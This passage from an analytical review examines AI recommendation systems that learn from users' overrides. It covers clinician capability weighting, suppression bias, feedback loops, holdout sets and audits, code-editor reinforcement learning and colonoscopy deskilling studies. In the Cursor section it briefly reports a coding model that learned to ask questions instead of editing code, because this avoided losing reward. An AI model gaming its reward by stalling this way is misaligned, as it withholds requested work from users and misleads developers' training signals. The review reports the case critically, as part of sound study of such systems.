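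A small change doesn't always mean that the recommendation was nearly right. Editing a dose takes fewer clicks than starting a new order, and a clinician who has just read "20 mg" may settle on a figure close to it. The proposed formula also doesn't use the extra information, since it treats a modification exactly like a rejection with a known alternative. Singh and colleagues leave algorithms that use the difference to future research.

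### Weighting clinicians by capability

Counting every choice equally makes sense only if everyone is equally able to judge. Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 in each clinical area. An internist might have 0.9 for heart failure and 0.4 for kidney disease. The weight of her choices is

weight = b0 + b1 × κ

The constant b0 ensures that even the least capable clinician has some influence, and b1 determines how much capability adds.

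The system estimates each clinician's capability from her choices instead of measuring it directly. It first holds the scores fixed and checks how well they predict her choices. If they predict them well, it estimates her capability as high. It then holds the capabilities fixed and recalculates the scores, giving more weight to clinicians with high capability estimates. It repeats these two steps. Singh and colleagues suggest updating capabilities every week and scores every month. During the first four to eight weeks, the software would follow medical guidelines and weight all overrides equally, with rough estimates of capability based on credentials and experience.

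They believe they are the first to separate competence from preference in this kind of learning. That claim seems too strong, since the survey by Liu and colleagues lists models from as early as 2020 that include a measure of each annotator's reliability. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, even lets a person's reliability vary from one question to the next.

Tests outside medicine suggest that such weighting helps most when many of the judges are unreliable. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of online workers together with the scores of the items they compared. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Allowing for reliability raised accuracy from 79.01% to 79.21%. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from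 68.04% to 69.59%.

The gain on faces may have been small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of all workers, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model became much less accurate, and the methods that estimated reliability held up best. But some of these spammers answered at random, and random errors tend to cancel out, unlike the shared error of clinicians who all avoid the same difficult treatment.

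### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues are most concerned about training a model on rejections as preferences. They call it *suppression bias* when a model unlearns a correct but difficult recommendation because many users cannot carry it out. For example, a model could stop recommending SGLT2 inhibitors if many clinicians refer their patients instead because they have never prescribed one. The loss could be serious, since good advice could help most with treatments that clinicians find difficult.

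Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to this problem "by construction", but a simplified weighted vote shows that the protection depends on how many clinicians are on each side and how capable they are. Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and reject the drug in favour of referral, while the other 15 have a capability of 0.9 and accept it. Assume for now that the system knows these capabilities and treats accepting the drug as preferring it to referral.

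| b0 | b1 | Total weight of the 35 who reject | Total weight of the 15 who accept | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| 1 | 2 | 49 | 42 | Referral |
| 1 | 5 | 70 | 82.5 | Drug |

With b1 at 2, each capable clinician counts twice as much as each of the others, but the others outnumber them by more than two to one, so the drug still loses. It wins only if b1 is more than about 3.1 times b0. If only nine of the 50 clinicians had accepted the drug, it would lose for any positive values of b0 and b1, because a clinician with a capability of 0.9 can never count more than 4.5 times as much as one with a capability of 0.2.

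A developer could make b1 very large, but would then depend heavily on a few people. If experienced clinicians share a bad habit, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital, the weighting strengthens it. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. They don't say how to choose the two constants.

The vote is simpler than the proposed system, which appears to apply each weight twice, once in the probability formula and again when it adds up the records. If the equations are read literally, the squares of the weights decide which option wins. With b1 at 2, the drug would then win by 117.6 to 68.6. So even with the same constants, the result depends on whether the weights are applied once or twice.

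The model's ranking also depends on what the developer assumes patients would get without the drug. If the developer assumes no treatment, the 15 acceptances show only that the drug is better than nothing, which doesn't contradict the 35 clinicians who preferred referral to the drug. The model would then rank referral first, the drug second and no treatment last, whatever the weights.

More basically, the formula treats low capability as randomness. A clinician with a low weight chooses almost at random, but if the drug is better, the formula still gives her at least a 50% chance of accepting it. In an illustration by Singh and colleagues, experienced internists reject the drug 15% of the time and nurse practitioners early in their careers reject it 80% of the time. The nurse practitioners are avoiding something they don't know how to do, not choosing at random, and the formula can produce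 an 80% rejection rate only by giving the drug a lower score than referral.

A better formula might include a separate term for how difficult each clinician finds the action. The developer could then explain the nurse practitioners' rejections without lowering the drug's score. As another defence, Singh and colleagues suggest sorting overrides by type and giving less weight to those due to lack of capability when calculating the scores. This should help if the system can recognise these overrides, but it relies partly on the same estimates of capability to do so.

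### When agreement counts as capability

The vote depended on knowing in advance who was capable. In the proposal, the system has to infer this from how well clinicians' choices match its own scores, which can make an early mistake worse.

Suppose the system starts by counting everyone equally, so that referral wins by 35 to 15. It then looks for clinicians who agree with its scores and finds the 35 who refer their patients. If it gives them a capability of 0.9 and the 15 experts 0.2, then with b1 at 5, referral wins the next vote by 192.5 to 30, and its share rises from 70% to 87%. The large b1 let the drug win when the capabilities were correct, but here it makes the error harder to reverse.

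*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations. Its method jointly learns the scores and how much to trust each expert, and can reverse a distrusted expert's answers. With three reliable experts and one who consistently preferred the worse option, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three unreliable ones, it got the ranking backwards every time. In a larger test with ten experts, it usually succeeded when the reliable experts outnumbered those who preferred the worse option, and failed when they didn't.

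In these runs, every option started with the same score and every expert with the same trust, so the first step followed the majority. The result can depend heavily on this starting point. With large random starting scores instead, the method found the right ranking in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts.

Real clinicians may judge poorly in only some of their decisions. A nurse practitioner who avoids one drug because he can't manage it may make excellent decisions about the rest of a patient's treatment for heart failure, and the system might rightly rate his capability in that area as high. But it would then give heavy weight to his rejections of that drug too. To avoid this, the system would need to estimate his capability separately for each kind of recommendation, with fewer decisions to base each estimate on.

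Starting from medical guidelines would favour the SGLT2 inhibitor, because the clinicians who accept it would look capable. It would also favour any mistakes in the guidelines. An internist who rightly departs from them because of a fact missing from the chart would look less capable than a colleague who follows them without thinking.

The software recommends the action with the highest score, so a clinician who accepts every recommendation agrees with the scores almost perfectly. The careless clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations could therefore be rated among the most capable in the clinic. Singh and colleagues recognise that automation bias can distort the scores, especially early on. They hope to detect it by monitoring how much each clinician's responses vary and by comparing her acceptances with patients' outcomes.

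Skill is also harder to estimate from a choice between two options. *REALM* (2026) tests a method that estimates annotators' expertise without knowing the correct answers. The method ranked the annotators correctly in every test. On tasks with several possible answers, it estimated the best annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. But on a task with only two possible answers, its estimate was 0.28. This is another reason to record what a clinician did, not just whether she accepted the recommendation.

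### Checking the scores against patients' health

Singh and colleagues recognize that a model could reproduce errors shared by the clinicians it learned from. They propose testing the model on cases left out of its training, using what later happened to the patients. If the actions it prefers tend to go with worse outcomes, the developers should discard the model and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

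This is a sensible safeguard, because a patient's health doesn't depend on what most clinicians believe. It should work best for conditions such as high blood pressure, where treatment takes effect within weeks and clinics measure the result routinely.

It would work less well for hospital admissions. Suppose 10% of untreated patients go into hospital within 90 days and the drug reduces this by 26%, to 7.4%. Even in a randomised trial, researchers would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A referral usually only delays the drug, so the real difference would be smaller and the groups would need to be larger. A clinic with 10,000 patients, only some of whom have heart failure, could suppress a useful drug for years before the mistake showed in its patients' outcomes.

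Another problem with ordinary records is that clinicians choose whom to refer. Singh and colleagues say that developers must therefore use methods such as propensity score matching, which compares patients who were about equally likely to get each treatment. But these methods can't adjust for information that the clinician had but the records don't contain.

Developers also can't learn from a failed test which clinicians to trust next time. Choosing them by credentials and experience may not work, because Angelova and colleagues found that experience did not predict which bail judges performed well.

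A clinic may be able to find out more quickly whether its clinicians reject a drug for lack of skill by giving a random half of them the dosing schedule and laboratory checklist that Singh and colleagues propose. If this half rejected the drug much less often than the others, lack of skill or confidence would be a likely explanation. The clinic would still have to check that they hadn't just become more willing to follow on-screen recommendations.

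The paper reports no results from any such test. Singh and colleagues, whose company is developing the approach, wrote in April 2026 that validation was under way, but no results seem to have appeared as a preprint by May 2026. The best evidence on capability weighting so far comes from simulations and online workers, and it supports the general idea better than it supports this method.

### A code editor that learns from its users

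Some software companies already train models on acceptances and rejections. The code editor Cursor has a feature, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), on the company's website, explains how Cursor trains the model on these responses. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

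Cursor gives the model a reward for each decision and adjusts it to make well-rewarded decisions more likely. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, among other things. This method doesn't need preference pairs, and the published formula doesn't use what the programmer typed instead. Training requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

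Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers mainly benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, which is useful when a tool interrupts them all day. Cursor hasn't reported whether the accepted code was any better.

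A competitor, GitHub, achieved similar figures in another way. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes training a model on volunteers' editing sessions and then refining it with scores from a large language model. GitHub used acceptance rates to decide which version to release. Its November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The products differ, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but a company can evidently get such an improvement without using every rejection as training data.

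Cursor's published formula does not protect against suppression bias, and it gives an expert's acceptance the same weight as a beginner's. Suppose a suggestion would fix a subtle security flaw, but only 20% of programmers understand it well enough to accept it. Its average reward is 0.20 − 0.25, or −0.05, so the model learns not to show it.

Cursor has since had a related problem with Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model partly on what users do with its edits. In a randomised comparison, edits by the updated model remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But at one point the model started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose any reward for code it hadn't written. The share of its responses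 that edited code was falling sharply when Cursor noticed and corrected the reward.

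## Checking a model that learns from its own users

A model that learns from clinicians' overrides can fail less visibly than a coding model that stops editing code, because its recommendations influence the decisions it later learns from. For example, if it makes clinicians less willing to disagree, its recommendations will appear from the records to have improved.

### How recommendations shape the records

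If a clinician accepts a mediocre recommendation without much thought, that acceptance enters the training data as support for the recommendation, and the next version of the model becomes more likely to repeat it. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) analyses this kind of loop, in which people make decisions with a model's help and developers train the next version on those decisions. If people improve on the recommendations, the next model will be better. Once people no longer improve on them, the process can settle, and the quality it settles at can vary. A system may therefore stop improving while many of its recommendations are still wrong.

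Sühr also ran an experiment on a task with known correct answers. People improved on recommendations from models of many levels of quality, but they would have done even better by following the recommendations rationally. Paying them for better decisions had no detectable benefit, so an organisation can't assume that bonuses would make its records more reliable.

People may also follow a recommendation that they have considered carefully and believe is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study cases in which a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. If a judge releases a defendant against the software's advice and he commits a crime, she will have more to explain than if the software had agreed with her.

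Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who cares only about these costs releases a defendant if his probability of misconduct is no higher than

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the software recommends detention, she expects an extra personal cost, Δ, should she release him and he commits misconduct. Her threshold falls to

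c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose c₁ is 1, c₂ is 4 and Δ is 5. The judge would normally release defendants with a risk of up to 20%, but when the software recommends detention she releases only those with a risk of up to 10%. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15% after considering the software's advice, she detains him, even though she would normally release him at that risk. The record shows that she agreed with the software, and any private information behind her lower estimate is lost.

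The extra penalty might come from an audit, a lawsuit or bad publicity. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommendation gives them something to measure a loss against. The pressure is often one-sided. A judge who detains a defendant despite a recommendation to release is unlikely to get into trouble, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Records from such a court would contain too few objections to cautious recommendations, and a model trained on them could become more cautious than the judges are.

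McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the judge and the court otherwise want the same thing, a higher personal penalty never improves decisions and can make them worse than they would be with no recommendation. They didn't measure this penalty in a real court or hospital, but they cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely if they saw it at the start than if they gave a provisional judgement first. This is another reason to record some judgements before people see the recommendation.

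### When a recommendation disappears

A model may score a recommendation so low that the software stops showing it. Clinicians then cannot accept it, so the model gets no evidence that the score was too low. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem.

In their hypothetical example, the software recommends referring certain patients to a cardiologist, but the organisation has taught its clinicians to refer as few patients as possible. The clinicians reject the referrals, so the model gives these referrals a lower score and the software recommends them less often. A small group of patients do need a cardiologist, but the software no longer flags them. When their heart failure gets worse, nothing in the records connects this to a missing referral.

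Weighting clinicians by capability, the proposed defence against suppression bias, can make this worse if the clinicians with the most weight share the habit. Meanwhile, the usual measures look good. Clinicians rarely override the software, the scores are consistent with their choices, and the estimates of their capability are stable. A filter that hides alerts that doctors tend to ignore can fail in the same way.

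### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers override 80 of those and 40 correct ones, so the override rate is 12%. A year later, the rate has fallen to 6%. The table compares two possible explanations.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | At the start | Better model | Less careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 100 |
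| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 24 | 35 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 36 | 25 |
| Override rate | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 (2%) | 6 (0.6%) | 65 (6.5%) |

If the model has improved, reviewers still catch 80% of its errors, but it makes fewer of them. If the reviewers have become less careful, they catch only 35%, and more than ten times as many errors get through as in the first case. Overriding a correct recommendation may also lead to a bad decision. If it always does, and overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects the error, bad decisions fall from 60 to 42 in the first case and rise to 90 in the second.

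A manager who checked only the overridden cases would probably worry about the wrong group of reviewers. With the better model, 24 of the 60 overrides (40%) are right, compared with 35 of 60 (58%) with the less careful reviewers. These figures also cast doubt on the hope that the remaining overrides will be more informative as the software improves. If reviewers keep making mistakes of their own at a similar rate, a larger share of overrides will be mistaken as the model gets better, and retraining on all of them could undo some of the progress.

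A better algorithm can have a higher override rate. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had 1,083 people each make 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, so participants didn't need help with them. One algorithm gave the advice that would be right most often across all applicants of a given personality type. Another left engineering applicants out of the calculation and gave the advice that would be right most often for applicants in sales and communications.

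| Algorithm | Recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Best advice for all applicants | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Best advice for sales and communications | 25.6% | 81.6% |

Participants often overrode the algorithms' advice on engineers, and they were right to. But they could see exactly how their algorithm chose its recommendations, which real users seldom can, so overrides in a hospital may be less accurate.

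### Leaving some cases to people alone

To find out why its override rate has fallen, an organisation needs evidence from outside the override records. It could have people decide some cases without the software. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for scores that predict a patient's risk of illness, and calls these cases a holdout set.

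Without a holdout set, a score's success can make its replacement inaccurate. Suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 30% risk of a complication. Doctors see this in the score and respond with a treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. If a developer retrains the score on the new records, it will put the risk for these patients at 10%. If doctors then decide that these patients don't need treatment, the risk goes back up to 30%.

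The patients in the holdout set bear the cost of this check, because their doctors decide without a score that might have helped. But if the set is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone else. With N patients, n of them in the holdout set, the expected number of bad outcomes is roughly

n × h + (N − n) × e(n)

where h is the rate of bad outcomes without a score and e(n) is the rate with a score trained on n held-out patients. As an invented example, let N be 10,000, h be 0.06 and e(n) be 0.04 + 1/n. A holdout set of 100 leads to about 501 bad outcomes, one of 700 to about 427, and one of 3,000 to about 462. The best size is therefore around 700. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues provide methods for estimating the best size, and demonstrate them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

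A holdout set that minimises total harm may still be unfair to the people in it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that to update a model safely, developers need recent data on patients treated without it. A hospital can most easily justify withholding the model while nobody knows whether it helps, and would struggle to do so once a trial has shown that it prevents deaths. For less serious decisions, it could keep the holdout group small and change its members regularly, so that the same patients don't always go without the model.

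Old records are a partial substitute, since some date from before the model could influence anyone. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical models, describes a study of feedback loops in hospital data. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. Repeated updates could also increase false alarms while the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, looked stable. The ranking can stay the same even if every patient's score goes up and more of them set off an alarm, so a hospital should count false alarms separately.

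### Withholding recommendations at random

A hospital can also have the software calculate a recommendation for every patient but hide it from the clinician in a small random sample of cases. The developer then compares the clinician's decision with the hidden recommendation.

If clinicians disagree with 12% of hidden recommendations but override only 6% of displayed ones, seeing the recommendation evidently changes their decisions. This may be for the better, since good advice should change some decisions. The hospital also needs to compare how patients fared in the two groups and watch whether the gap grows over time. A small gap doesn't rule out deskilling, because clinicians who have lost skill may repeat what the software usually recommends even when its recommendation is hidden. Detecting that requires testing clinicians without the software on cases with known correct answers.

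The check needs few cases to measure disagreement, but many more to detect a difference in patients' health. If the hospital hid 1% of the model's recommendations to 50 clinicians, it would have 200 to 300 hidden cases a week at the volume Singh and colleagues estimate. Within a few weeks, it could distinguish a disagreement rate of 12% from one of 6%.

Withholding a warning about a dangerous allergy to get better data would be wrong, but withholding borderline recommendations is easier to justify. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that withholding advice when the algorithm is least certain could improve decisions, because it frees people from the pressure to agree. However, a test limited to borderline cases can't show whether clinicians would notice when a confident recommendation is wrong. If the software withholds recommendations only when it is uncertain, clinicians may also learn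 to treat a missing one as a sign of doubt. The hospital should therefore choose at random among the cases where withholding is safe, and tell staff that a missing recommendation has no meaning.

### Inserting known errors

An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch errors by giving them some recommendations it knows are wrong. In the invented example, reviewers who were as careful as before would catch about 16 of 20 of these errors, while the less careful ones would catch about seven. The test should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

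The organisation should test reviewers with simulated or past cases that can't lead to a real order, since missing an error in a live case could harm a patient. But people may concentrate harder in an obvious test than during routine work. Mixing test cases into daily work would be more realistic, though it takes time from real patients and could make staff distrust the software. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff beforehand that test cases will appear, and to tell them which cases were tests as soon as they have responded to each one.

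Developers also can't insert errors that nobody has thought of. The system's own past mistakes are probably the best material, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Twenty cases would be enough to reveal a large decline across a group, but too few to judge one clinician fairly.

### Auditing accepted recommendations

The errors that reviewers missed are all in recommendations they accepted, so an audit has to include accepted recommendations. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about one error with the better model and about 14 with the less careful reviewers. If a specialist needed 15 minutes for each case, the audit would take 50 hours.

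The specialists should first judge each case without seeing the software's recommendation or what happened to the patient. Knowing that a decision turned out badly can make the reasoning behind it look worse than it was. They can then use the outcome to look for problems they missed. Singh and colleagues point out that hospital admissions and deaths are the easiest outcomes to observe, while gradual decline and symptoms that patients report themselves are much harder. An audit based on admissions could therefore miss patients who are slowly getting worse. Singh and colleagues recommend checking what share of outcomes the organisation records for each group of patients.

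An audit can also distort the records it is meant to check. If managers investigate only overrides that ended badly, they make it riskier for staff to disagree with the software and give them more reason to go along with bad advice. It would be safer to audit accepted and overridden cases at the same rate and to keep the results out of decisions about pay or discipline.

### Looking for recommendations that have disappeared

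An audit of accepted recommendations misses anything the software has stopped recommending. Singh and colleagues therefore propose monitoring what it no longer recommends, comparing its output with medical guidelines, and periodically testing low-ranked recommendations on cases left out of its training.

In the cardiology example, the developer could run the current model and an earlier version on the same past patients. A cardiologist would then examine some of the patients whom only the earlier version would have referred. She should come from another organisation, because local specialists may share the habit of referring too few patients.

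This review takes specialists' time, and many recommendations will have disappeared for good reasons. Guidelines may be out of date or unsuitable for a particular patient, so a difference from them is only a reason to investigate. Showing clinicians low-ranked recommendations would produce new evidence, but it would also interrupt them. The hospital should start with past cases and restore a recommendation only if specialists think it was wrong to drop it.

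### What methods for imperfect compliance assume

Some learning methods account for people not always following recommendations. They look for the recommendation that leads to the best result after people have responded to it, which may differ from the best action.

In their 2024 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess describe how to do this with an experiment that randomly assigns cases to different recommendation rules, one of which may be to give no recommendation. For each kind of case, the developer then chooses the recommendation that led to the best average result. This doesn't require knowing why people comply, but it does require several assumptions:

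- The recommendation affects the result only through the decision. This fails if a clinician who reluctantly follows advice monitors the patient less carefully.
- A recommendation never pushes people towards the opposite action.
- People respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. This fails if a rule that gives a lot of bad advice makes clinicians distrust its good advice too.

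The method can also choose only from recommendations made by at least one of the tested rules. If no tested rule recommended seeing a cardiologist, the experiment can't show that a referral would have helped.

When no such experiment is available, McLaughlin and Spiess propose finding the cases where people make mistakes on their own and recommending the opposite action only in those cases. Their basic version assumes that people are at least as willing to follow advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. An overconfident expert could easily violate this assumption. The method also requires knowing what would have happened under either decision, which ordinary override records don't include.

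*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from people's past responses and adds random noise to each one to protect their privacy. The paper tests the method on a simulated driver-assistance system that recommends one of five accelerations. If every driver obeyed, the best advice would be to accelerate gently. In one scenario, however, only 45% obey, and 44% of drivers advised to accelerate gently brake instead. Drivers advised to keep a steady speed usually do so or speed up.

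The expected loss, a measure of how bad the resulting driving is, can be calculated from the paper's figures.

| Share of drivers who obey | Loss if the advice is to accelerate gently | Loss if the advice is to keep a steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.023 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.894 | 0.897 |

At 45% compliance, recommending a steady speed is better, even though gentle acceleration is the better action. At 80%, recommending gentle acceleration is slightly better.

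The method assumes a fixed traffic situation, a limited set of possible actions and a known loss for each action. A hospital would find it much harder to specify the loss from every treatment for every patient. The simulation involved no real drivers and used 3.2 million synthetic records for each of the five recommendations. At the volume Singh and colleagues estimate, 50 clinicians would need more than ten years to produce as many records in total.

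Ma and colleagues also assume that people's compliance stays the same while the records accumulate. This assumption is especially doubtful for a system that learns from its users, because each update can change how much they trust it. Records from drivers who obeyed 45% of the time would lead to the wrong advice once they obeyed 80% of the time. An organisation that uses such a method should measure compliance again after every major update.

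## Measuring whether experienced staff lose skill

Measuring compliance after each update shows an organisation how staff respond to its system, but not how well they would decide without it. That requires measuring their performance with the software switched off.

### What a sound test needs

Researchers need to test people without the software twice, once before they start using it and again after they have used it for some time. With only the later test, researchers can't tell who has lost skill and who never had much.

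Performance can also change for reasons unrelated to the software, such as new equipment or a busier schedule. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that never gets the software, so that they can subtract its change:

loss due to the software = fall among users − fall among non-users

Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients before their hospital introduces AI, and in 22% afterwards when they work without it. Over the same months, the rate at hospitals that never had AI falls from 28% to 25%. The AI can then account for only three percentage points of the six-point drop. Ideally, researchers would assign the software to hospitals at random.

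The patients before and after should also be similar, since a doctor who starts seeing younger people will find fewer growths even if her skill hasn't changed. The study also needs enough patients to distinguish a real fall from chance.

Colonoscopy suits such tests well. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination, and a hospital can switch them off.

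### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known result in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI then turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

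The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers then adjusted for the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and differences between the doctors. This gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a detection rate of 28.4% means odds of about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, or a rate of about 21.5%. The adjustment therefore made the estimated fall slightly larger.

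The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Rate without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results, which are partly due to luck, to be followed by more ordinary ones. It may also explain part of the larger fall among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of their 14 male colleagues went from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall average, because the researchers didn't pick the centres for their high rates.

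*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection from critics, that a real loss of skill should have shown in the study's other measures, which didn't fall significantly. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. It missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the number of adenomas varies a lot from patient to patient.

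The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The doctors may have missed mainly small growths, which are easier to overlook. If so, the harm to patients could be much less than the fall in the detection rate suggests.

### Changes in patients, workload and time

The patients examined after AI was introduced differed somewhat from those examined before. Their median age was 59 instead of 62, 45.4% were men instead of 38.0%, and more were sedated. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the changes in sex and sedation make the fall in the detection rate more striking, because men have more adenomas and sedation should also raise the rate. They found that the rate fell by between 6.7 and 8.1 percentage points among younger women, older women and younger men, but changed little among men of 60 or over.

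However, younger patients have fewer adenomas, and the researchers adjusted for age only by whether a patient was above or below 60. This would not correct for a centre seeing fewer 75-year-olds and more 62-year-olds. The centres' records also lacked the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients, so the analysis could not fully account for who came and why.

The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, nearly doubled from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. It rose because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, about three to five weeks after the AI arrived, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas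 because they were rushed or tired.

This weakens the workload explanation. The researchers counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the additional ones probably replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. But the suspension strengthens the objection about patients. People from further down a waiting list may have had less serious symptoms and fewer adenomas, and a table of ages and sexes would not show that. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have distorted their result. They had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were hurrying.

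The researchers kept both periods short to limit the effect of other changes over time. They argue that doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to become noticeably better or worse in a few months. Osmani counters that if such skills are stable, it's surprising that AI could erode them in three months, and that the doctors may have changed their habits instead of losing an ability.

The detection rate with AI is also puzzling. At 25.3%, it was higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Something else, such as the change in patients, may have reduced detection on all days. Another possibility, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that the usual trials of these systems exaggerate the benefit of AI, which averaged 8.1 percentage points in 20 randomised trials. Doctors in such trials use AI for some patients and work unaided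 for the rest, so the benefit would look too large if using AI made them worse at working unaided. The Polish figures can't settle this, because the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% could easily be due to chance.

A comparison group of Polish centres without AI would have resolved much of the argument, because they went through the same suspension of screening that winter. If their detection rates had also fallen by six percentage points, that would have been strong evidence that AI did not cause the drop.

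### Less skill or less effort

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to help may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen while AI was searching for growths. Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) found in another experiment that people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected support from a computer. Both experiments suggest that help, or the expectation of it, changes how hard people look. The change could happen within a day and might disappear as quickly.

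In a letter to the journal, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on each frame of the video and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They say that the Polish results show reallocation already happening, but that claim is too strong because the researchers didn't measure what the doctors focused on or whether any other part of their work improved.

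Lost skill and lapsed concentration have the same effect on a patient whose adenoma is missed, but they call for different responses from the hospital. A doctor who has stopped concentrating may need only a reminder that the AI is off, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. A test could distinguish the two by giving doctors a strong reason to concentrate and checking whether their old performance returns.

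In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and say that rigorous trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before the clinics introduced AI, while they used it, and after they removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so their conflicting results don't come from rival groups.

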